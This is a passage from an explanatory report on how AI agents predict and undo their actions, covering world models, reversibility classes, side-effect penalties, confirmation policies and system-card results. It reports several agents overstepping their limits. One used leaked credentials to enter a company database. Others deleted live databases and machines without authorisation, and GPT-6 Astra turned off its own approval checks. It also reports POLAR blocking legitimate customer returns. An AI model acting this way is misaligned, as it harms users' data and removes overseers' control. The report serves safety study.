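The malicious package was public for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that automatically install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. According to the July report, the model had not known the company existed. In its written reasoning, the model took the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

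So the damage depended on how strangers had set up their programs, which nobody could have learned by studying the registry. People are even harder to predict. Someone who receives an email may ignore it, forward it or act on it before a correction arrives. Agents can also interfere with each other. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts at a task running at once in the same live system. If one attempt deletes a record, the others find it missing, and their predictions about it are wrong.

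Many responses to an agent's action follow rules that the agent could look up. For example, a company may have set its code repository to publish every change to the main branch, and the settings will show this. It is therefore worth checking which services react to a change before making it, though this will not reveal what customers do when they see the new version.

### Errors that grow

In some systems, a tiny difference at the start becomes a large one later. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz noticed this when he restarted a weather simulation from slightly rounded numbers and got quite different weather. If an error doubles at each step, an initial error *e* becomes *e* · 2ⁿ after *n* steps. Each thousandfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting measurement then adds only about ten steps of useful forecast, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

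A world model also adds a new error at every step. Suppose this error is at most ε and each step can multiply the existing error by up to *L*. After *H* steps, the total error can reach ε(*L*ᴴ − 1)/(*L* − 1). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a growth rate close to this. With *L* = 2, the total can reach 1,023ε after ten steps. With *L* below 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − *L*).

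Small errors in a weather forecast keep doubling, but most of what an agent does on a computer does not amplify errors in this way. Copying a file does not double any error, and a wrong character in a file path either matters completely or not at all. Doubling errors are more of a problem for the later effects of an action, such as how a market responds to a series of automated trades.

For ordinary agent tasks, counting right and wrong predictions is more useful. When the trained agent in *Qwen-AgentWorld* explicitly predicted a result, it was right 78.3% of the time. If that rate held at every step and errors were independent, the chance of ten correct predictions in a row would be 0.783¹⁰, or about 9%. For a 90% chance of getting all ten right, the agent would need to be about 99% accurate at each step.

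Errors are rarely independent, so 9% is only a rough guide. A single misunderstanding can cause several wrong predictions, which leaves more runs with no errors than the calculation implies. But the result could also be worse, because the agent made its predictions after reading the real result of each previous step. If it had to predict ten steps without seeing any results, its later predictions would start from its own earlier guesses.

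Reading the environment again after each step helps because the next prediction then starts from what happened, so an error in the last one need not carry over. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists this re-anchoring among the methods that reduce compounding errors but do not eliminate them. Li, Wang and colleagues measured the effect in their simulated online shop. They had GPT-4o work through each purchase inside a world model, then repeated the same actions in the actual shop environment. The success rate was 56% of what GPT-4o achieved when it worked in the shop directly. When the simulation began with real search results, the figure rose to nearly 100%.

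Re-reading reveals only what the new reply contains, so it can miss a hidden fact. It also comes after the action, which is too late if the action was irreversible. An agent with nine harmless steps and one deletion to carry out can recover from wrong predictions about the nine if it notices them, but it has to predict the effects of the deletion correctly the first time and should base that prediction on a fresh reading.

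Better accuracy on single steps does not guarantee better plans either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a small simulated task, TwoRoom. One-step prediction error differed sevenfold between the best and worst versions. On short tasks the more accurate versions also planned better, but on longer ones the two most accurate did worse than choosing actions at random. The versions also differed in how much history they used, so accuracy may not be the cause. A planner can also make prediction errors worse by choosing the option with the best predicted result. If four options are equally good, it will pick the one whose result the model overestimates most.

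### What a capable agent must have learned

One mathematical result seems to favour prediction. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. The theorem measures the agent's ability with two numbers, *n* and δ. The greatest number of sub-goals that a goal can contain in sequence is *n*. The failure rate is δ, defined so that the agent achieves every such goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would.

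The proof recovers the world model from the agent's choices. Researchers offer the agent two incompatible goals, for instance one that requires a certain event to happen often and one that requires it to happen rarely. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice carries information about how probable the event is. Repeating this with different goals gives an estimate P̂ of the true probability P that an action leads to a particular state, with an error of at most:

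|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The guarantee gets tighter as the agent becomes more reliable or handles longer goals. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model grew more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, although the agent still failed completely at some of them.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety. For an agent with *n* = 50 and δ = 0.1, the estimate can be off by at most about 11 percentage points if an action has an even chance of leading to some state. If an action has a 1% chance of destroying the data, the error can be up to 2.1 points, so an estimate of zero satisfies the theorem. An agent can therefore be very capable overall without having learned that the danger exists.

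The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change, that the agent sees its full state, and that every state is reachable from every other. The last assumption excludes irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part and to agents that choose partly at random. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, but it doesn't imply that an agent knows facts it has never observed.

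Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also does not show that an agent uses its world model when it acts. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, made little use of its ability to recognise a real system.

### Four kinds of trial run

A trial run partly avoids these problems because its result comes from a system's behaviour rather than a model's description of it. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, recommends that agents test dozens of actions in isolated simulations before choosing one. Trial runs differ in how much of the real system they involve.

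Many command-line programs have a dry-run option that lists the changes they would make without making them. For example, the file-copying program rsync can show which files it would delete. A dry run takes little effort and uses the real files, so it would expose a mistyped folder name immediately. But it relies on the program's developer having written an accurate preview, and because it writes nothing, it may not reveal that the disk is too full for the real run.

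A database transaction groups changes so that they all take effect together or not at all. An agent can begin a transaction, delete the bookings it thinks are out of date, check how many records the database reports as deleted, and then cancel. If it expected 200 and the database reports 48,000, it can discover the mistake before the deletion becomes permanent. The trial uses real data, but the database may lock the deleted rows until the transaction ends, which makes other users wait. Some commands cannot be undone this way. In MySQL, a widely used database system, deleting a whole table takes effect at once, even inside a transaction. A transaction would not have helped PocketOS either, because the agent deleted the storage that held the database.

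**Copies.** An agent can run the action on a duplicate of the system, such as a restored backup or a container (an isolated environment with its own files). The action then runs in full, including any errors it causes along the way. Later sections cover file systems that keep an agent's changes separate until someone commits them. Copying is often impractical, however. Li, Inan and colleagues give the example of a company workspace with millions of entries, where privacy and access rules may forbid duplication. A company also cannot copy an outside service it doesn't control.

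**Emulated tools.** A language model can stand in for a tool by writing its replies. In 2023, ToolEmu used GPT-4 this way so that researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without building every tool. *Qwen-AgentWorld* is a later example. An emulator can produce rare conditions on request, which is useful for testing how an agent handles them. In one of the Qwen team's prompts, the emulator simulates a computer with 2 GB of free disk space, so that a large software installation downloads normally and then fails. But an emulated reply is only a prediction of what the real tool would do, so it can't establish that a particular deletion is safe.

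Li, Inan and colleagues combined emulation with facts from the live system. Their simulator can make up to six read-only queries before it predicts an action's result, and it can use a short program to calculate the exact output. Each answer can guide the next query. For example, a customer record may identify an account, which may identify a policy containing the exception that decides the outcome. If each of three lookups could point to any of ten places, following the chain takes at most four reads, while a method that chooses all its reads in advance may have to cover most of the 1,000 possible paths.

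Agents worked through tasks in simulation, then carried out the chosen plan in the benchmark's actual environment. On customer-service tasks for a retailer, GPT-5.4 completed 49.1% with the new method, compared with 5.3% when the simulator relied on a description in its prompt. The method also beat a world model trained for the purpose by an average of 12.4 percentage points. But on office tasks involving three applications, GPT-5.4 completed only 34.8%, even after choosing the best of 16 simulated attempts. Looking things up makes simulation much more useful, but simulation is still far from reliable on complicated tasks.

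### What a trial run leaves out

A trial can succeed only because the test system differs from production. The test system may have a hundred customer records where production has millions, or lack the nightly job that depends on the table the agent would remove. The trial may also not be separate from production at all, which is more dangerous.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit account of such a case. Claude Opus 5 was working on a personal website with direct access to its live database. It ran a command from Prisma, a database toolkit, that normally only reports differences between two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma empties and rebuilds a throwaway "shadow" database, but the agent gave it the address of the live one. The command affected all 22 tables, and two disappeared entirely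 because they were missing from the old files Prisma used for rebuilding. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources.

The command was only supposed to make a comparison, so a rule that automatically approved previews would probably have allowed it. Separate credentials would be a stronger protection, because if the trial account has no permission to change production, a command sent to the wrong address fails with an error instead of causing a loss.

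Conditions can also change between the trial and the real run. A dry run may list twelve old files for deletion, and a colleague may save a thirteenth that matches the same pattern before the real command runs. The agent may also write a slightly different command the second time. One remedy is to carry out exactly what the trial showed. Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and other infrastructure, can save its list of proposed changes and apply that list later. It refuses if its record of the system has changed in the meantime. With a database, the agent can keep the transaction open while someone checks the number of deleted records, then commit that same transaction, though this makes other users wait longer.

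Effects on outsiders are the hardest to test in a trial run. An agent can check an email's formatting and links by sending it to a test address, but it can't learn this way how 20,000 customers will respond. Publishing the malicious package to a private registry would have shown that it installed correctly, but not that 15 strangers' systems would run it. A company can learn more by emailing 20 customers before the other 19,980, although the effects on those 20 are real.

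## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Judging whether an action can be reversed takes fewer facts than forecasting all its consequences. An operator can know that an email to 20,000 customers can't be unsent without knowing how they will respond. The relevant facts are whether a copy of the earlier state exists, who can restore it, and whether anyone outside has already seen or used the change. Someone who knows the system can often settle these questions once for each tool, before any agent runs.

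Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as well as the action. tianpan.co's *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* gives the example of a deleted database row, which is gone unless someone has set up the database to keep deleted rows. A request to Railway's API deleted PocketOS's volume immediately, but after Railway changed the API, the same request would have left the volume recoverable. A model could not have determined from the text of the request which rule applied.

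Reversibility is also separate from permission and severity. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to use a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. For example, the PocketOS token permitted the deletion. They also note that a reversible action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it. Taking a hospital's booking system offline for an hour is easy to reverse but could be very harmful. An irreversible action can also be trivial, such as sending a colleague a message with a typo.

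### Getting back to an earlier state

The formal definitions come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action *a* in state *s* as the best achievable chance of seeing *s* again:

φ(*s*, *a*) = sup_π P(*s* occurs again later | the agent takes *a* in *s*)

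Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and "sup" means using the policy most likely to get back. The action is reversible if φ is 1 and irreversible if φ is 0. A stricter version, φ_K, requires getting back within *K* steps.

A real computer almost never returns to exactly the same state, because clocks advance and logs grow, so someone has to decide which parts of the state must match for an action to count as undone. That decision can hide damage. If it includes the sender's mailbox but not what the recipients know, deleting a sent message counts as fully undoing the send, even if the recipients have already read it.

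A related measure also takes account of how long the return takes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

R(*x*; *y*) = max_π E[γ^N]

where *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y* and γ is a discount factor, for instance 0.99. A state three steps away then has a reachability of about 0.97, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

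The simplest penalty is 1 − R(*x*; *y*), where *x* is the current state and *y* is the state the agent should be able to return to. But every irreversible action then incurs the maximum penalty of 1, so once the agent has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking more.

### Penalties for side effects

Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is to count how many states the agent has put out of reach. Relative reachability compares the current state *x* with a baseline state *b*, which stands for how things would otherwise have been, and averages the loss over all states in the set *S*:

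d(*x*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ_s max(R(*b*; *s*) − R(*x*; *s*), 0)

Suppose the state records only which of three files exist, and the agent can delete files but never recreate them. With all three files present, the agent can reach all eight possible states. If γ is 1, the time needed to reach a state doesn't matter, so deleting one file leaves four reachable states and a penalty of 4/8, or 0.5. Deleting all three leaves one state and a penalty of 7/8, or 0.875. The penalty grows with the number of files deleted but doesn't depend on which files they are, so the researchers suggest giving more weight to states that people value more.

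The agent's total reward is its task reward minus β times this penalty. The larger β is, the less harm a given benefit can justify. The agent should still break eggs when told to make an omelette, but it should walk around a vase when told to cross a room.

The choice of baseline can create new problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In one test in a simulated restaurant, the agent took a dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In a test with a vase on a conveyor belt, the agent earned its reward by rescuing the vase, then put it back to break because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

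Comparing each action with doing nothing for one step removes both incentives. The comparison must also forecast what happens afterwards, or it misses delayed effects, such as a vase that is placed on a conveyor belt and breaks two steps later. It also fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash that spills the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it.

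Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals unrelated to its task and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(*s*, *a*) − Q_i(*s*, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(*s*, ∅)

Q_i(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The auxiliary goals can be random because an action that wrecks the surroundings tends to interfere with most goals, including the one the designers meant but failed to write down. In the experiments, five random goals were enough. The version that planned ahead behaved as intended in all five small grid worlds the researchers tried.

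The vertical bars in the formula mean that it penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. Turner and colleagues did this because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the penalty also discourages desirable change. For example, it would penalize an agent for repairing a broken build system, because the repair makes many other tasks easier.

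The method is also sensitive to the weight λ. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and made the penalty fraction exactly 1. The reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished. Delayed effects also caused problems. With a simpler version of the method that looked only one step ahead, the agent disabled the off switch. It could still disable the switch after waiting one step, so disabling it immediately looked nearly equivalent to waiting, and the penalty was 1 when it should have been about 250.

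*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also accepts scoring functions other than Q-values, which is useful because the exact calculations don't scale. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a folder of 30 files already has more than a billion possible states if each file can be present or missing.

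### Learning from the order of events

Grinsztajn and colleagues learn from recordings instead of listing states. If one situation comes before another but never after it, the step between them is probably irreversible. For example, people see broken glass after whole glass, not before it. The researchers train a classifier on pairs of observations in shuffled order to estimate ψ(*s*, *s′*), the probability that *s′* comes after *s*. *Learning to Undo* (2025) explains that a value near 1 suggests the step from *s* to *s′* is irreversible, and a value near 0.5 means the two have no consistent order.

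Averaging ψ(*s′*, *s*) over the states *s′* that an action can lead to gives an estimate of the action's reversibility, φ̄(*s*, *a*) = E[ψ(*s′*, *s*)]. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that φ̄ is at least half the true chance of returning to *s* under the policy that produced the recordings. If the estimate is 0.05, an agent following that policy has at most a 10% chance of returning.

The guarantee is much weaker for the question that usually matters, which is whether anyone could undo the action deliberately. If the policy takes every available action at least 10% of the time, an action that someone can undo in five steps may have an estimate as low as 0.1⁵/2, or 0.000005. Only an estimate below that proves that the action can't be undone in five steps. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, the researchers show a push that takes at least 17 moves to undo.

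The estimate was still useful. An agent penalized for irreversible moves learned to solve all 1,000 Sokoban levels in the test set. In another game, where stepping on grass spoils it, an agent that rejected any action with an estimate below 0.2 learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a similar classifier to decide when a robot should ask for human help.

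The method can label an action irreversible just because the agent never happened to undo it. If an office agent always reads a contract before filing it, the recordings don't show that it could take the contract out again. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using agents that vary their behaviour. Training data is also a problem for deletions in production, because the classifier learns that a deletion is irreversible from recordings in which one has already happened. Raising the cut-off blocks more irreversible actions but can also stop the agent from learning its task.

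### Five classes for real tools

Waghmare and Sufi have people declare in advance what recovery would take, using five classes. They applied the scheme to a registry of 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act | Reading from a database | 333 |
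| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Committing code in Git | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Creating a database table | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Unstaging changes in Git | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Not possible | Never act without authorisation | Running a query that changes a database | 115 |

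Exact restoration, the standard for R1, has three conditions:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
2. The person or agent responsible can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because only Railway could restore the data, and the third because customers were already waiting at the rental counters. It would have been R4 according to Railway's documentation, but it fits R3 given what actually happened.

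Because of the third condition, sending content to outsiders is always R4, even when the sender can delete the message later. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) likewise counts sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read it, although the mailbox has only gained a message. Neither scheme grades how much the disclosure matters. The four tiers from tianpan.co do, with a separate top tier for catastrophic actions, but they combine reversibility with severity.

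A tool's class can depend on how the agent uses it. The registry includes rules that lower the class for narrow, harmless uses, such as previewing a file edit without saving it. The classifier assigns R4 to any call it does not recognise. An operator can also lower a private file edit to R1 by saving a copy first, but the original class returns if the copy fails. The classifier checks that someone has confirmed the copy, but does not make or test the copy itself. In the researchers' recovery experiments, one R1 tool's documented undo did not always restore everything.

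### How far the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi translated developers' Model Context Protocol labels into their own classes. Read-only tools became R0, and tools that reach outside systems became R4. Among the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 had a different class in the registry. The developers' labels put 85 of these in a higher class and 33 in a lower one. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the labels cannot express compensation, so no tool translates to R2. But ten tools that the registry places in R4 had labels that translate to R0.

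For 61 tools, the labels and the registry differ on whether the agent should ask before acting. A harness relying on the labels would act without asking for 20 tools where the registry requires it to ask, and would ask for 41 where the registry does not require it.

These figures measure disagreement, not error, because the registry is itself a draft that the researchers prepared with AI assistance. Their human check was weak because Sufi, who reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Sufi's ratings matched the registry for 75 of the 148 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. The disagreement was greatest in R1, the class where the suggested policy lets the agent act without asking. Sufi kept one of the 31 tools there and moved the other 30 to higher classes.

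Some of the disagreement is about where an action's effects end. The registry classes a change by how recoverable the change itself is, even if the system also sends a notification. A reviewer who counts the notification as a disclosure will choose R4. Until people settle such questions the same way, two companies could apply the same five classes and get quite different permissions.

The classes also did not reduce the number of questions. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary recorded sessions, their gate would have paused to ask 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that asks before any state-changing action. The gate did better on sessions in which an attacker had planted instructions. It paused all 29 identifiable attack actions, while the simple rule paused 18. The gate caught the other 11 because it treats a web request as a possible leak once the agent has read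 private data.

### Searching for a way back

A class in a registry is fixed in advance, but whether an undo exists can depend on what is in the database at that moment. POLAR, which Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) introduced in *POLAR*, looks for one each time an agent proposes a state-changing call:

1. Beforehand, a person records how each tool relates to the others: which call exactly reverses it, which one partly compensates for it and at what cost, and which effects nobody can reverse.
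2. When the agent proposes a call, the program reads the current state and searches for an inverse sequence, a series of calls that would undo it.
3. Each step in the sequence gets a score. An exact inverse scores *w*, the recorder's confidence in the entry, and a compensating step scores *w*(1 − loss). An irreversible effect scores 0.
4. The sequence as a whole scores as low as its weakest step. The program blocks the call if the score is below 0.80 or no sequence exists.

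With a confidence of 0.95, for example, a compensating step that loses 10% of the value scores 0.855 and passes, and one that loses 20% scores 0.76 and fails. The program does not run the inverse sequence or simulate the state after the call, so a passing score means that a way to undo the action has been specified but not tested. If the person recorded how to cancel an invitation but forgot that sending it also sends an email, POLAR could approve the invitation.

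Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. At the airline, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. At the retailer, five of the six models did worse, and GPT-OSS-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR most often blocked calls for returns and exchanges there, which customers legitimately ask for.

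Even the airline gains may have little to do with POLAR's search for a way to undo each action. When the researchers restricted POLAR to exact inverses, which none of the airline's tools had, it refused nearly every change. Qwen3-8B's reward still rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 gain from the full method in the same set of runs. Task reward also doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody checked which of the 1,745 blocked calls would have caused harm.

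### When an interruption is worth its price

An undo route tells the operator how bad a mistake would be, which is one of the three numbers needed to decide whether to ask. The others are the chance of a mistake and the price of asking. If an action has probability *p* of being wrong, a wrong action costs *L*, and an interruption costs *c*, asking a reviewer who catches every mistake is worthwhile when

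*p* · *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of deleting the wrong data. If the loss is unrecoverable and costs $20,000, the expected loss is $100. If a backup reduces the loss to $200 of someone's time, the expected loss is $1. Asking first takes five minutes of a person whose time costs $60 an hour, or $5, so the agent should ask before the unrecoverable deletion and go ahead with the recoverable one. Asking about the recoverable deletion becomes worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeds 2.5%.

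*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule in terms of confidence. The agent should ask when its probability of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*. This threshold is 99.975% for the unrecoverable deletion and 97.5% for the recoverable one.

Real reviewers miss things. If the reviewer catches only a share *d* of the mistakes, asking saves *d* · *p* · *L*:

| Deletion | All mistakes caught | Half caught | 4% caught |
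|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable, $20,000 | $100 | $50 | $4 |
| Recoverable, $200 | $1 | $0.50 | $0.04 |

If asking about the unrecoverable deletion costs $5, it is still worth doing when the reviewer catches half the mistakes, but not when the reviewer approves nearly everything and catches fewer than 5% of them. Going ahead without asking is still unsafe in that case, since the expected loss is about $100. Even with a reviewer who catches half the mistakes, an expected loss of about $50 remains.

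A snapshot may be a better use of money. If a $2 snapshot turns the $20,000 loss into a $200 one, it cuts the expected loss from $100 to $1, even if nobody is paying attention. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues more generally that a better model, prompt or planner cannot make an action easier to undo once it has happened. Only changing the tools can do that, for example by adding a way to cancel or moving the irreversible step to the end. A better model can still make fewer mistakes.

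The calculation changes when the reviewer makes the decision instead of only vetoing bad ones. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a rule for an agent that can hand a task to a stronger model, and the same rule applies to a human reviewer. If the reviewer is right with probability *q*, handing over costs *c*, and a wrong decision costs *L*, the agent should hand over only when its own chance of being right is below *q* − *c*/*L*. For example, if a wrong decision costs $20,000 and handing over costs $5, an agent that is right 99.5% of the time should not hand over to a reviewer who is right 99% of the time, because that would raise the expected cost from $100 to $205.

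Many systems use a simpler rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent ask whenever the action is irreversible, its confidence is low or the cost exceeds a budget. This rule needs no estimate of the loss, which helps because such estimates are often poor. But the agent has to ask about every email, including one where a mistake would cost $20 and the expected loss is ten cents. A rule based only on reversibility would also let the agent shut down the hospital's booking system without asking, because someone can switch it back on, even though an hour offline is harmful. Expected loss is a poor guide for a business that could not survive the actual loss. If an agent makes 200 unreviewed deletions, each with an independent 0.5% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake is about 63%.

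The cost of an interruption also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several agents that share one person and finds that each answer delays the other tasks waiting for that person. If a $5 question holds up four other tasks at $3 each, its total cost is $17. The study recommends coordinating questions centrally, and letting agents keep working after they ask and withdraw any question they resolve themselves.

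The error rate *p* is the hardest number to estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan, and inferred each model's confidence from how often it passed the decision to a human. Average confidence ranged from 76% to 97%, while average accuracy was only 75% to 80%. An agent that puts its error rate at 0.5% when it is really 5% won't ask about the $200 deletion, even though the expected loss is $10. The same agent would still ask about the $20,000 deletion, because asking a reliable reviewer is worth the cost at any error rate above 0.025%.

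A model can learn the arithmetic from worked examples. After training on them, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and asking in all but one case, which was borderline. Its prompt included an estimate of the prediction's accuracy. Without that estimate, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%.

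## Whether the agent asks before a risky action

A rule for when to ask only helps if the harness or the model applies it. A harness asks for confirmation every time an action matches its rules, but it misses risky actions that the rules don't describe. A model can take the whole situation into account, but it may carry on without asking.

### Four ways to trigger a request

The simplest design is a fixed list of actions that always need approval, such as payments, deletions and changes to who can open a file. If the harness enforces the list, the model can't skip the approval step. But the list can miss dangerous actions, such as deleting files with a shell command, and require approval for harmless ones, such as emailing a lunch invitation.

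In another design, the agent asks only at the last step. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company trained ChatGPT agent, an early product that could use websites on a person's behalf, to ask just before it completed a purchase or sent an email. The person could then check the finished order or message. This works if the earlier steps are harmless. But if a user tells an agent to cancel a flight and book the next one, and the agent asks only before paying for the new ticket, it has already canceled the original flight.

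ChatGPT agent also had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites, such as email and bank accounts, which paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. Watch mode doesn't rely on the model to recognise a risky step, but it takes up the user's time throughout, and a user who is active on the page may not be reading it. It also doesn't suit agents that people leave running for hours.

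The fourth design leaves the choice to the model, usually with written guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a confirmation policy included in the model's instructions. OpenAI sets the rules for high-risk actions, and developers can adjust others. OpenAI can change the policy quickly, without training a new model. But the policy works only if the model follows it, as with the written warnings against destructive commands that failed to protect PocketOS.

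Asking also doesn't help if the agent doesn't wait for the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the model in simulated hacking exercises. Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, it had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. A harness that holds the action until a person responds would prevent this.

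An agent with enough access can turn off requests for approval. In one of the internal coding tasks that OpenAI replayed in simulation, a user wanted a helper that would run every hour, fix failing tests and merge the fixes. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission in its chat, source-control and task-tracking connections, and turned off approval for individual actions. Approval settings therefore need to be somewhere the agent can't change them.

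### OpenAI's tests of confirmations

In 2025, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considered this an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. For critical actions, such as payments, the figure was between 99.9% and 100%.

Later models scored similarly on what appears to be the same kind of test. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes messages and 0.94 for other confirmations. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its generation, scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.93 in the same categories, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

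For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a harder test that measures what the agent does rather than whether it asks. The agent works in realistic applications for email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without the confirmation policy, which users get by default.

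| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8% without the policy, and from 7.4% to 4.3% with the default settings. Adding the policy to the older model reduced them almost as much as replacing the model did. For Astra, the policy made little difference to most other outcomes.

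Sol's 7.4% is consistent with its score of 0.98 for confirming financial transactions, because a model can ask reliably when it recognises that a payment needs approval and still fail to ask when it wrongly thinks the user has already agreed. The harder test creates more opportunities for that mistake. Its tasks are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't show how often users encounter these problems.

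The results also omit how many tasks each model finished and how often it asked unnecessarily. An agent that asked about everything would do very well on this test. OpenAI does treat needless questions as a fault in another test, which checks whether agents avoid work by asking permission when the task is clear and no policy requires them to ask.

### Accidental data destruction

Overwriting a file seldom looks like a decision that needs approval, so OpenAI tests for it separately. The agent gets a coding task in a project that also contains someone else's changes, and must complete it without destroying them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 for avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.86 for GPT-5.4. In a harder test, the agent must reverse its own changes after a long session and leave the user's alone. GPT-5.5 scored 0.52 for reversing its changes perfectly, up from 0.18 for GPT-5.4, but the score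 for preserving the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57.

GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.88 in OpenAI's July 2026 results. Earlier models had extra instructions telling them to be careful. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without those instructions and to work more independently. Both models scored 0.44 for finishing the task correctly and overwriting nothing. If these scores are shares of tasks, Sol overwrote something in 17% of them, and in another 39% it overwrote nothing but failed to finish the task correctly.

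OpenAI found a more serious case while monitoring its own staff's sessions. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), labelled 1, 2 and 3 in the published summary. Sol couldn't find those names where it was looking, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It stopped programs that were running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

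A general rule requiring approval before deleting a virtual machine might not have helped, because the user had already approved a deletion. The approval needed to cover only the three named machines, so that the agent would have to ask again before deleting any other. The failed search was also a clear sign that something was wrong. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to the model's eagerness to finish and partly to its assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Sol behaved this way more often than GPT-5.5, but still rarely.

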